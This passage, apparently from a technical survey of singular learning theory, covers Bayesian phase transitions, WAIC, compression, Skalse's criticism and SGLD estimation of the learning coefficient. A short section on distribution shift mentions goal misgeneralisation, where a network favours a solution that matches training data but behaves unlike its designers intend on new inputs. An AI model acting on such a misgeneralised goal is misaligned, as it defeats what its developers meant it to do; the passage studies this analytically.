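A lead of 84 nats means odds of about 4 × 10³⁶ to one, so at 10,000 examples the more accurate region has practically no posterior probability. Near the tie, each further example shifts the difference by about 0.009 nats, so the odds go from ten to one for the simple region to ten to one against it within only about 500 examples.

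This shift of most posterior probability from one region to another as n grows is called a Bayesian phase transition. In a regular model with a single best parameter, the posterior only narrows around that parameter as data accumulate. In a singular model, the posterior can jump to a distant part of parameter space, and Watanabe warns that this makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

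If one region has both the lower loss and the lower λ, there is no transition, again ignoring the constants. With more than two regions, some may never hold most of the posterior. Suppose the example had a third region, with a loss halfway between the other two. If its λ is 5 above the simple region's, the posterior moves to it at about 9,100 examples and then to the accurate region at about 31,000. If its λ is 15 above, the posterior moves directly from the simple region to the accurate one. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derive the general rule that each transition in a sequence must reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before.

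### What the constants and the noise can change

The constants c_i can greatly change the value of n at which the two solutions tie. Suppose the accurate solution fixes 40 directions that the simple one leaves free, which accounts for the gap of 20 in λ. Along each direction, the loss rises by hx²/2 at a distance x from the solution, where h is the curvature, and the prior is a normal distribution centred on the solution with standard deviation σ. Each direction then adds ½ log(1 + nhσ²) to the free energy, which is close to ½ log n + ½ log(hσ²) for large n. The constant terms for the 40 directions add up to 20 log(hσ²), which the example above took to be zero.

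| hσ² | Constant added to the accurate region | Tie near n = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −92 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | −46 | 14,600 |
| 1 | 0 | 19,800 |
| 10 | +46 | 24,800 |

The rows differ only in the curvature or the width of the prior. A constant can even remove the transition. In the example, the simple region's lead peaks at 132 nats when n = 2,000, so a constant of more than 132 nats in favour of the accurate region would keep that region ahead throughout. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that changing the prior in the two regions can delay or eliminate a transition.

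Chen and colleagues calculated such a shift for a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They compared two solutions with a loss gap of 0.035 and an estimated gap of 2 in λ. Without constants, the free energies of the two solutions are equal at n = 327. Adding the contribution of a standard normal prior moves the tie to n = 380. They assumed that this contribution is the main part of the constant and did not calculate the rest.

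All this assumes that the prior is positive at the solutions. Jeffreys' prior, which some statisticians favour because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so it is zero at singular points. Under this prior, λ is at least d/2, and degenerate solutions lose their advantage.

The loss gap also varies by chance, because L_n, unlike L, depends on which examples were sampled. The difference nL_n(w_1) − nL_n(w_2) is a sum over examples, so by the central limit theorem it fluctuates around its average by about s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two log-likelihoods on a single example. If s = 0.1, the fluctuation is about 14 nats at n = 19,800, enough to move the tie by about 1,600 examples in either direction.

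These fluctuations matter even more when two regions have exactly the same true loss. If the regions make different predictions on the data, the random term of order √n eventually outgrows the difference in their λ log n terms. With s = 0.1 and a gap of 20 in λ, the two are about equal at ten million examples. With more data than that, the choice between the regions depends more on the particular sample than on λ.

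Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) worked this case out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. In one example, they fit a single sigmoid curve to a symmetric plateau that falls off on both sides. The curve can follow the left or right slope equally well, but not both. Because the posterior can settle on whichever optimum fits the sample better, the average free energy gains a negative term proportional to √n, which Watanabe's formula does not contain.

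In the case of most interest for alignment, the two regions instead make identical predictions on every input that the data distribution can produce, and differ only on other inputs. Their losses then agree on every data set, so there is no such noise. The odds then favour the region with the lower λ by n^Δλ times a bounded factor. With a gap in λ of 20 and n = 10,000, the log odds are 184 nats before constants, and more data of the same kind only increases them.

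### Conditions of the theorem

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the model stays the same size while n grows. It also requires an analytic log-likelihood, a compact parameter set, and a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio.

Networks built from analytic functions, such as tanh, the sigmoid and the exponentials in attention layers, meet the analyticity condition. ReLU networks do not, because the ReLU has a corner at zero. Averaging over the inputs sometimes smooths the corners away. In the ReLU autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied, the true loss is analytic at many, but not all, of the important solutions. Watanabe notes that the theory still holds if K is an analytic function multiplied by a positive function.

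*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves an upper bound on the free energy of deep ReLU networks with more units than they need. The bound limits how much such a network is penalised for its spare parameters. An upper bound alone cannot show which of two regions has more posterior probability, because that also requires a lower bound on the free energy of one of them.

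The parameter set must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Engineers rarely impose such a limit, but trained weights are finite, so a large enough box contains them. However, the loss may have no minimum at finite weights. If every input has one certain label, for example, a classifier can usually keep lowering its loss by scaling up its output weights. The minimum over the box then lies on its boundary, where the bound λ ≤ d/2 need not hold.

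**The variance condition.** Write f(x,w) for the log-likelihood ratio log[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)], with x standing for a whole example. The condition says that, for some constant C and all w near the solutions,

E[f²] ≤ C · E[f].

The right-hand side is C times the excess loss K(w), so the noise has to vanish along with K. Otherwise, the cancellation of zeros in the derivation fails. The condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, because E[f] is then about half of E[f²] when f is small. It also holds if the model is regular at its best parameter. Watanabe says it generally fails when the true distribution is outside the model and the model is singular. Nagayasu and Watanabe's sigmoid is an example, since moving from one optimum to the other leaves E[f] at zero while E[f²] is positive.

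A language model is certainly singular, and it almost certainly cannot represent the distribution of human text exactly. So the theorem is not guaranteed to apply to it, even at its best parameter. The condition is also in doubt when comparing regions, because an inaccurate region by definition does not contain the truth. Chen and colleagues assume that the condition holds in each region.

Elliott and colleagues face the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and the regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, takes the place of the loss. They prove a version of the formula for this setting. Under their assumptions, the variance condition holds at every global minimum, but it must be checked case by case at degenerate local minima that are not global. They add that the formula holds at every local minimum without the condition if the true regret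 is used instead of its estimate from data. The noise-free part of the derivation above leads to the same conclusion for supervised learning. A failure of the variance condition therefore affects the random part of the free energy but not the volume term λ log n, though the random part may be large enough to matter.

The theorem describes the limit of large n and does not establish how many examples are enough. Watanabe writes that in deep learning even a huge sample is "far smaller than the infinity". For example, a weakly curved direction with h = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 1 contributes ½ log(1.01), or 0.005 nats, to the free energy at n = 10,000. The limiting expression ½ log n + ½ log h gives −2.3. The true contribution can't be negative, because it is minus the log of the average of exp(−nK) over the prior, and that average is at most one. The direction counts towards λ, but it adds almost nothing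 to the free energy until n approaches a million.

A large network can have many such directions, so the effective complexity at a realistic n may be well below the λ that applies in the limit of large n. For text, n is also hard to count, because words in the same document are not independent draws. Chen and colleagues think it may be difficult to establish by theory alone whether the formula is valid for a given network and range of n, so they compared its predictions with samples from the posterior.

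## What the learning coefficient says about generalisation

A model generalises well when its loss on new examples is close to the lowest loss it can reach. The free energy scores data that the learner has already seen, but the loss on the next example follows from it. The Bayesian learner predicts example n+1 by averaging over the posterior, which gives that example a probability of Z_{n+1}/Z_n. Its loss on the example is therefore F_{n+1} − F_n. On average over data sets, the leading terms of F_n are nL(w_0) + λ log n, and one more example raises them by about L(w_0) + λ/n. Hence

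average test loss ≈ L(w_0) + λ/n.

This subtraction is not a proof, because the remainder in the free energy could also change from one example to the next. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) gives a rigorous proof under much the same conditions as the free energy formula. We can check the result on a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, which has λ = 1/2. If the coin is fair, the predicted average excess loss after 100 tosses is λ/100 = 0.0050, and the exact value is 0.0049.

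A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so its average excess loss after ten million examples is 0.05. A singular model of the same size with λ = 20,000 has an excess loss of 0.002, which the regular model would need 250 million examples to match. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much data a singular model needs. The excess loss doesn't include L(w_0), so a model with a low λ still predicts badly if even its best parameters fit poorly.

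Both figures also assume that n is large enough for the formula to hold. If every direction in the regular model has a curvature h of only 10⁻⁸, and the true parameters are drawn from a standard normal prior, each direction adds h/[2(1 + nh)] to the average loss. The million directions together then add 0.0045 instead of 0.05. A critical blog post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues more generally that the error of Watanabe's approximation at finite n could be very large in a high-dimensional network, even exponential in something like the number of parameters.

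The posterior doesn't always favour the region that would predict new examples best. In the earlier example, where the two regions differ by 0.01 in loss and 20 in λ, their expected test losses are equal when 20/n = 0.01, at 2,000 examples. The posterior moves to the accurate region only at about 19,800. Between these two points, the simple region holds nearly all the posterior probability, although the accurate one would predict better. This delay occurs because the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, including the early ones, when the simple region predicted better.

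### Training loss and WAIC

The gap between training loss and test loss depends on another constant, the singular fluctuation ν. For each training example, compute the variance of log p(y_i|x_i,w) as w ranges over the posterior, and add up these variances. The sum V is the functional variance, and ν is half its average value in the limit of large n. Measured from the training loss of w_0, the Bayesian learner's average training loss is

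(λ − 2ν)/n,

so test loss exceeds training loss by 2ν/n on average.

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2. Training loss is then d/(2n) below the loss of w_0, and test loss is d/(2n) above it. The gap between them, d/n, is the correction in the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians have long used to estimate test loss from training loss.

For most networks nobody knows λ or ν, but anyone who can sample from the posterior can compute V from the training data. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is

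WAIC = training loss + V/n.

Since V averages 2ν, WAIC equals the test loss on average, up to terms smaller than 1/n. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others, gives the same value as WAIC up to terms of order 1/n², but computing it directly requires n separate posteriors.

Watanabe illustrated these results with a network of three inputs, three tanh units and three outputs, fitted to data from a network with one unit. He drew 100 data sets of 200 examples each.

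| Quantity, measured from the loss of w_0 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| Training loss | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |

He estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν at about 7.9, whereas a regular model with 18 parameters would have 9 for both. The regular formula would predict an excess test loss of 0.045, well above what he measured. WAIC came close to the right average without using λ.

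WAIC is less informative on a single data set. Watanabe proved that the cross-validation error and the true excess loss add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms, and λ and n do not vary between data sets. So when a sample happens to give a low WAIC, the model's true test loss tends to be high. In the experiment, the correlation between WAIC and true test loss was −0.87.

These results are for predictions averaged over the posterior, but engineers use a single parameter setting. In Watanabe's theory, the average excess loss for a single random draw from the posterior is (λ + ν)/n, or 0.068 in the tanh example. In a singular model, the average excess loss for the parameters that best fit the training data is also larger than λ/n, and Watanabe advises against using maximum likelihood for such models. Applying λ/n to a trained network therefore requires a further assumption about which parameters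 SGD finds.

### λ as a description length

Because the free energy is a code length, λ also measures how far a solution can be compressed. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model. The sender describes some parameters and then sends the data in a code based on them. Describing the parameters less precisely takes fewer bits, but the data then take more bits to send. The total message is shortest when the imprecision adds an excess loss of order 1/n, the same tolerance as in the free energy. Statisticians call the preference for the shortest total message the minimum description length principle.

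*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a two-part code for singular models. The code uses finitely many reference distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is close to one of them, and gives shorter names to those that occupy more of the parameter space. If the model contains the true distribution and the examples are independent, the message is longer than the ideal one by λ log n − (m−1) log log n nats, plus a bounded term. With ten million examples, the leading term is 11.6 million bits for the regular model with a million parameters and 465,000 bits for the singular model with λ = 20,000.

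Engineers compress networks more crudely by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues argue that if a rise in loss of ε is tolerable, each weight should need about (λ/d) log_2(1/ε) bits. Their argument requires a cell of the rounding grid to have no more volume than the region of good parameters, but a cell that meets this condition may not fit inside the region. For example, if K = x² and a second parameter y is free, the good parameters form a long strip of width 2√ε. The volume condition allows cells with sides of 2ε^(1/4), which are much wider than the strip when ε is small. The formula is therefore a heuristic, and only experiments can show whether it describes real networks.

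They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they clipped the weights to an interval and rounded them to evenly spaced values, choosing the interval that kept the loss lowest. They then compared an estimate of the LLC with the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. The relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² = 0.98 for the models shown, though they left some checkpoints out of the fits. When they compressed the weights by factorisation instead, models with a higher LLC again tended to be less compressible, but the relation was less close.

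The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. The LLC rises during training on every curve, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate, even if they grow for unrelated reasons. A loss increase of 0.5 nats is also far larger than the small tolerances that define λ, since it cuts the probability of the correct next token by about 40% on a typical example, though the authors report similar results at other tolerances. Finally, the formula predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, but the results section describes a linear relationship with the number of rounding values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. The authors regard the agreement mainly as an independent check on their LLC estimates, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. The experiment is useful for that purpose because a method unrelated to sampling ranks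 the checkpoints in much the same order.

### Programs as singularities

The length of a description in terms of parameters depends on how the model turns parameters into functions. Murfet and Will Troiani work out this dependence for computer programs in *Programs as Singularities*. Their programs are Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. For each symbol and internal state, a table of rules specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by reading an encoded copy of that machine's table.

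Murfet and Troiani make the code noisy by replacing each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values. The universal machine draws a new value whenever it reads that entry. Ordinary programs are the points where every entry is certain, and noisy codes fill the continuous space between them. With three symbols and two states, this space has 30 dimensions. The learner has to infer the code from inputs and their correct outputs.

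Let H be the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong output. H is a polynomial, and near a correct program the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of H, so the loss and H have the same learning coefficient λ. The Taylor coefficients of H come from counting "error syndromes", which are patterns of misreadings that make the output wrong. The second-order terms depend only on single misreadings. If A_i(x) is the number of ways in which one misreading of type i makes the output on input x wrong, then the (i,j) entry of the Hessian of H is 2E[A_i(x)A_j(x)].

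The Hessian shows some of a program's structure. When a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and has separate rules for each, a misreading in one set of rules never affects inputs that the other set handles, so the Hessian entries that link the two sets are zero. If a program uses two parts of its code in exactly the same way, the Hessian has two equal rows, so it is not invertible.

Error correction shows up in the higher terms. If a program still gives the right output after any C misreadings from a permitted set of d_J types, H has no terms of degree below 2(C+1). A ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/(2C+2)) then contains only good parameters, and so

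λ ≤ d_J/[2(C+1)].

Tolerating one misreading thus halves the general bound of d_J/2. The result holds only if the noise is confined to the permitted types. In the full space, a misreading in the last step can change the output because no later step can repair it. The extra rules that correct errors can also affect λ, so the theorem doesn't show that error correction lowers λ overall.

Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different learning coefficients, and so different shares of the posterior. A low λ here means that a program tolerates changes to its code, not that its code is short. According to the paper, the smaller terms of the free energy should also matter in such problems, and λ is only a starting point.

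### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) discusses whether a preference for low λ leads to good generalisation, a question Skalse had already worked on by other means. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A neural network can represent many functions that fit its training data and predict badly elsewhere. It can even fit random labels. Yet training usually finds functions that predict well, on far less data than it would take to rule out the bad ones.
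2. The network must therefore be biased towards certain functions. Skalse takes these to be simple functions, which suit the problems people actually face.
3. Watanabe's theorems show that the posterior comes to favour parameters with low λ, and that the Bayesian learner's test loss eventually becomes low.
4. Nothing in the theorems makes a function with low λ simple. That depends on the map from parameters to functions, and one can design a map that gives complicated functions the lower λ.
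5. The theorems therefore explain good generalisation only if we add that the functions with low λ are the right ones. And if we assume that the map favours simple functions, good generalisation follows without any mention of λ.

Skalse calls the theorem on test loss "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model. He accepts treating a trained network as a Bayesian learner, since he thinks SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling.

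His example for the fourth step is a polynomial with 15 parameters,

f(x) = θ_1x⁴ + θ_2θ_3x³ + θ_4θ_5θ_6x² + θ_7θ_8θ_9θ_10x + θ_11θ_12θ_13θ_14θ_15.

The simplest function that fits the single data point (1,1) is the constant 1. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters are free to move near it. Some commenters rightly doubted this. The data point fixes only f(1), whose derivative with respect to θ_1 is always 1, so λ = 1/2 at every solution. If the inputs vary enough to determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴ or 1. The two cases differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant.

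Skalse's argument holds despite the faulty example, because it needs only a model in which the lookup table has the lower λ. This is true of the model of Lau and colleagues that blends the identity function with a random lookup table. Replying under Skalse's post, Murfet immediately agreed that such models exist. He answered that λ measures how much more information is needed, within a given model, to refine a parameter that is already almost right, and that it was never meant to measure how complex a function is in itself.

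Murfet then distinguished between asking how models with too many parameters can generalise at all and asking why neural networks do so on real data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first question, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the variance condition and SGD. He thought it only reduced the second question to why networks' learning coefficients are low on natural data. Skalse replied that he could not have put his own criticism better, and accepted that the reduction was a real step. Murfet also conceded that introductory posts, including Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, could lead readers to expect more from the theory than it delivers.

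Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's statement that the theory "abstracts away" from the prior and the map from parameters to functions. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Skalse's main point. The theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, and they don't identify which maps give a low λ to the functions we care about.

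Other commenters offered reasons why low λ and simplicity should go together in neural networks. If a narrow network generated the data, a wider one has idle units at the solution, which lower λ. For example, in linear networks with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, λ is 50 when the true map has rank 10, 42 when it has rank 2, and 37.5 when it is zero. Another commenter pointed to ReLU networks with one input, which compute functions made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, so the parameters have more freedom to vary when the function has fewer visible bends. Liam Carroll, who had written one of the criticised posts, and Skalse also expected λ to track simplicity in practice, though Skalse insisted that this is an additional claim about networks and not a consequence of Watanabe's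 theorems.

Skalse is right on that central point, and the compression interpretation shows why. At most 2^b distributions can have descriptions of b bits or fewer, so no model can give short descriptions to everything. If a network has a low λ for the data it learns from, its architecture happens to suit those data. Watanabe's theorem gives the rate of learning that results from this match, but doesn't explain where the match comes from.

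Skalse's claim that λ then becomes unnecessary is less convincing. The assumption that networks favour simple functions does not give the size of the error, whereas λ/n is the average error for a particular model and a particular truth. The same reply applies to another of his complaints, that classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation with unlimited data. The classical theorem he cites uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a model can fit, to bound the worst-case error. One commenter noted that such bounds are far higher than the error networks achieve, and Skalse limited his claim to the infinite-data case.

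He also doubted that crossing points between lines of solutions dominate the posterior in ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic. For the loss min(|x|,|y|), with both parameters between −1 and 1, the volume of parameters with loss below ε is 8ε − 4ε². This volume has no logarithmic factor from the crossing, unlike the volume for x²y², so the origin gets no special weight. The objection is sound for that loss, but it is unknown how often the losses of real ReLU networks behave this way.

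### When the data distribution changes

The test loss in all these theorems is the loss on new examples from the training distribution. Watanabe draws the training and test examples independently from the same distribution q, and K, λ and ν are all averages or limits under q.

A mild change in the input distribution can increase the excess loss only by a limited factor. Suppose the model contains the true distribution, the correct distribution of outputs for each input stays the same, and no input becomes more than C times as common. The excess loss on each input is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and cannot be negative, so its average after the change is at most about Cλ/n. With λ/n = 0.002 and C = 100, the bound is 0.2. If inputs appear that had zero probability in training, C is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

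A small example shows what can go wrong when inputs differ from those in training. Let y = ax_1 + bx_2 plus normal noise of variance 1, where the true values are a = 1 and b = 0. In training, the two inputs are always equal, both 1 or both −1. The loss then depends only on a + b, so λ = 1/2, and after 10,000 examples the average excess loss is 0.00005. If the inputs then have opposite signs, the output depends on a − b, which the training data do not constrain. With independent standard normal priors on a and b, the excess loss on these new inputs approaches 0.38, however many training examples there are.

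The direction that the data leave unconstrained lowers λ from 1 to 1/2 and also determines the predictions after the change. Not every degeneracy carries this risk, since rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit leaves the output unchanged on every input. But λ does not distinguish between the two kinds of degeneracy, because it depends only on the loss under the training distribution.

Among solutions that agree on every training input, the posterior favours the one with the lowest λ, but the free energy formula does not guarantee that this is the solution the network's designers want. In goal misgeneralisation, it is not. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a good measure of complexity could help to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, because a network that has memorised its training examples should need more of its weights than one that has found a general rule. Their experiments compare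 the LLC with compressibility and do not test this suggestion.

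## Measuring the learning coefficient of a trained network

Where no exact formula for λ is available, researchers estimate the LLC by disturbing the trained weights at random and recording how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues proposed the estimator

λ̂ = nβ [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n,

where w* is the trained parameter setting. The samples come from a version of the posterior that stays close to w* and multiplies the loss by the inverse temperature β. At a more degenerate solution the disturbances raise the loss less, so λ̂ is lower.

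Suppose n = 100,000. Then log n is 11.5 and nβ is about 8,686. If the loss is 0.100 at the trained point and averages 0.123 over the samples, λ̂ is 8,686 × 0.023, or about 200.

Because the multiplier is so large, an error of 0.001 in either loss shifts λ̂ by 8.7. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples, measuring L_n(w*) on a single batch of 500 examples gives a typical error of 0.022, which shifts λ̂ by 194, as much as the estimate itself. Lau and colleagues therefore compute L_n(w*) on the whole data set.

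### Why the average recovers λ

One could in principle solve the free energy formula for λ, but the free energy is too hard to compute. Watanabe showed in 2012 that the average loss at a suitable temperature is enough.

As in the derivation of the free energy formula, we can sort the parameters by their excess loss t. Near the solution, the volume law says that the density of parameters at t is proportional to t^(λ−1) when m = 1. The posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβt), so t follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

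With the true loss, the estimate works for any β. We use β = 1/log n to suppress the effect of noise in L_n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the correct value is d/2, and the estimate averages (1 − β)d/2 when we measure the excess loss from the true parameter. At β = 1 the average is zero, because fitting chance patterns in the data lowers the loss enough to cancel the excess. At n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, the average is 91 per cent of the correct value.

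A smaller β also spreads the samples further out. In the example above, the average excess loss is 0.023, whereas at β = 1 it would be about 0.002. The estimate therefore describes how the volume scales at an excess loss of around 0.023, while λ describes the scaling as the excess loss approaches zero. The two can differ even with perfect sampling. For the loss x²y² with a uniform prior, the logarithmic factor in the volume makes the estimate from the exact average 0.41 at nβ = 8,686, although λ is 0.5.

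### The sampling algorithm

Sampling inside a small ball around w* is awkward, so Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a normal prior centred on w*. The samples then have a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where a larger γ holds them closer to w*. To draw them, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011:

1. Start at w = w*.
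2. Draw a batch of m examples, and compute the loss L_m(w) on the batch and its gradient. Record the loss.
3. Change w by −(ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)], and add to each weight an independent normal random number with variance ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The resulting path is called a chain.
5. Discard the early part of the chain, the burn-in. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.
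6. Run several chains with different random numbers and average their estimates.

The gradient term moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward their starting values, and the noise spreads them out. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD training.

A single direction in which the loss rises as hx²/2 shows how the settings affect the chain. The correct variance in this direction is 1/a, where a = nβh + γ, but the chain's variance settles at 1/[a(1 − εa/4)] after about 1/(εa) steps. With nβ = 8,686, γ = 1 and a step size ε of 10⁻⁵, a direction with h = 1 settles in about 12 steps, with a variance 2 per cent too large. A direction with h = 0.01 needs about 1,100 steps. If h = 100, εa is above 4 and the chain diverges. The steepest directions therefore limit the step size, and the chain must run long enough for the shallow ones to settle, because a chain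 that is too short gives an estimate that is too low.

The pull towards w* also makes λ̂ undercount shallow directions. Once the chain has settled, and ignoring step-size error, a direction with curvature h adds ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to λ̂, although it always adds ½ to λ.

| Curvature h | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.0001 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

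Batch size matters because the gradient of a batch is noisy, which spreads the samples out further. In a direction with h = 1, the gradient on a single example also has a variance of about 1 if the model matches the truth. With the same step size, this noise adds 38 per cent to the variance of the samples for batches of 500 and 4 per cent for batches of 5,000.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They choose it with a test borrowed from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that rejects some of its steps to correct numerical errors. They compute how often MALA would have accepted the steps of the SGLD chain, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. A lower rate means the steps are too large and should be reduced (their appendix gives this adjustment the wrong way round). They also advise lengthening the chain until the recorded loss stops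 rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is much too low.

### Tests on networks

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models with known learning coefficients, so Lau and colleagues used them to check the estimator. They generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and started the chains at the true weights. The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's exact values up to the largest size, including when the chains started at weights found by SGD. Each size class needed its own settings, from 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. Some chains diverged and gave no estimate.

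The agreement is impressive, but the test was easier than a real application. The outputs contained no noise, so the gradient noise vanished at the true weights. Aoyagi's formula also gives only a lower bound on the LLC of a randomly chosen solution, and the advice on settings comes largely from experience with the same family of models.

A second test compared SGLD, which uses batches, with MALA, which uses the whole data set at every step. Furman and Lau note that the estimator is not guaranteed to be unbiased when it uses batches. But on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers, the two samplers agreed for every data set size from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD was much faster. Since the true coefficient of this network is unknown, the test shows only that using batches changed the estimates little. The data also contained no noise.

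Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and trained five networks with each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower λ̂ and better test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs.

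They used the same SGLD settings throughout each comparison and removed by hand the few estimates that were negative or divergent. Fixed settings make the comparison fair in one respect, but also let curvature affect the result. As the table above shows, a direction with lower curvature adds less to λ̂ when γ and n are fixed, even if λ is the same. Small batches and high learning rates tend to lead SGD to flatter minima, so part of the difference may come from curvature.

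The language experiment used ten copies of a transformer with two attention layers and 3.4 million parameters, each trained from different random weights. The estimates were a small fraction of the number of parameters and varied little between copies, which shows that the method gives repeatable results on text. The values are harder to interpret because the run used β = 1/log 100, where 100 was the training batch size, and γ = 100.

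### Negative estimates and chains that do not settle

λ cannot be negative, but λ̂ can. This happens when the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than w*, usually because w* is not a local minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, a loss that slopes in a straight line with gradient g. In the notation used here, the estimate is then

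λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

With nβ = 8,686 and a gradient of length 0.01, this is −75 at γ = 100 and −754 at γ = 10. A real network's loss eventually curves upwards, which limits the effect. But a checkpoint from the middle of training usually has a nonzero gradient, which lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on γ.

A chain that starts at a true local minimum can also leave it for a better solution. Smaller steps or shorter chains would prevent this, but they leave the neighbourhood poorly explored. A larger γ would also prevent it, but hides the shallow directions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the usual rule of choosing γ so that the samples cover the minimum but not its neighbours. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10, though they used 100 in some of their experiments. They conjecture that the normal prior gives the same coefficient as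 the ball under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it or found the exact conditions.

In practice, γ often does little to keep the chain local. In a direction with no effect on the loss, a chain of T steps drifts by about √(εT), until the pull toward w* limits the drift at a distance of about 1/√γ. For the largest linear networks, √(εT) was 0.03 and 1/√γ was 1, so the samples stayed near w* because the chain was short.

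Nobody has proved that these chains converge to the right distribution. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reviews the known guarantees for SGLD and finds that they hold only if the gradient does not grow too fast far from the solution. Deep linear networks violate this condition. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for N > 1 its gradient grows faster than linearly. A theorem from 2011 shows that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges in this case.

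The loss x⁴ shows why. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and nβ = 8,686, once x exceeds about 3.4, the gradient step overshoots zero and lands further out on the other side, and each later step moves it further still. But typical samples lie within about 0.1 of zero, so a chain of practical length will almost never reach 3.4. This may partly explain why finite chains work, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard their success as an open theoretical problem.

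*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises SGLD for needing many passes through the data to settle and for relying on an ad hoc term to keep it local. Its alternative method estimates the volume around a network directly from a few samples, and can use the change in the network's output distribution instead of the loss. It also works far from a minimum, but the volume at a single tolerance is a different quantity from λ.

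### A benchmark for samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks to find out which samplers estimate the LLC reliably. They improved on the earlier test by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions of their network, which they could test in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Others were more typical, but the exact calculation is slow for these, so they used networks of at most about 10,000 parameters.

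One study compared SGLD with four variants. RMSProp-SGLD gives each weight its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients. Adam-SGLD does the same and also averages the gradients over recent steps. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum to the chain. On small networks, with each sampler at its best step size, the results depended on how degenerate the solution was.

| Sampler | Most degenerate solutions | Typical solutions |
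|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, variable | Accurate |
| RMSProp-SGLD, Adam-SGLD | Close or slightly high | Too high, little variation |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | Accurate, more variable | Accurate |

Plain SGLD's errors are a problem when comparing solutions because they exaggerate the difference between a very degenerate solution and a typical one. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the two adaptive samplers' overestimates.

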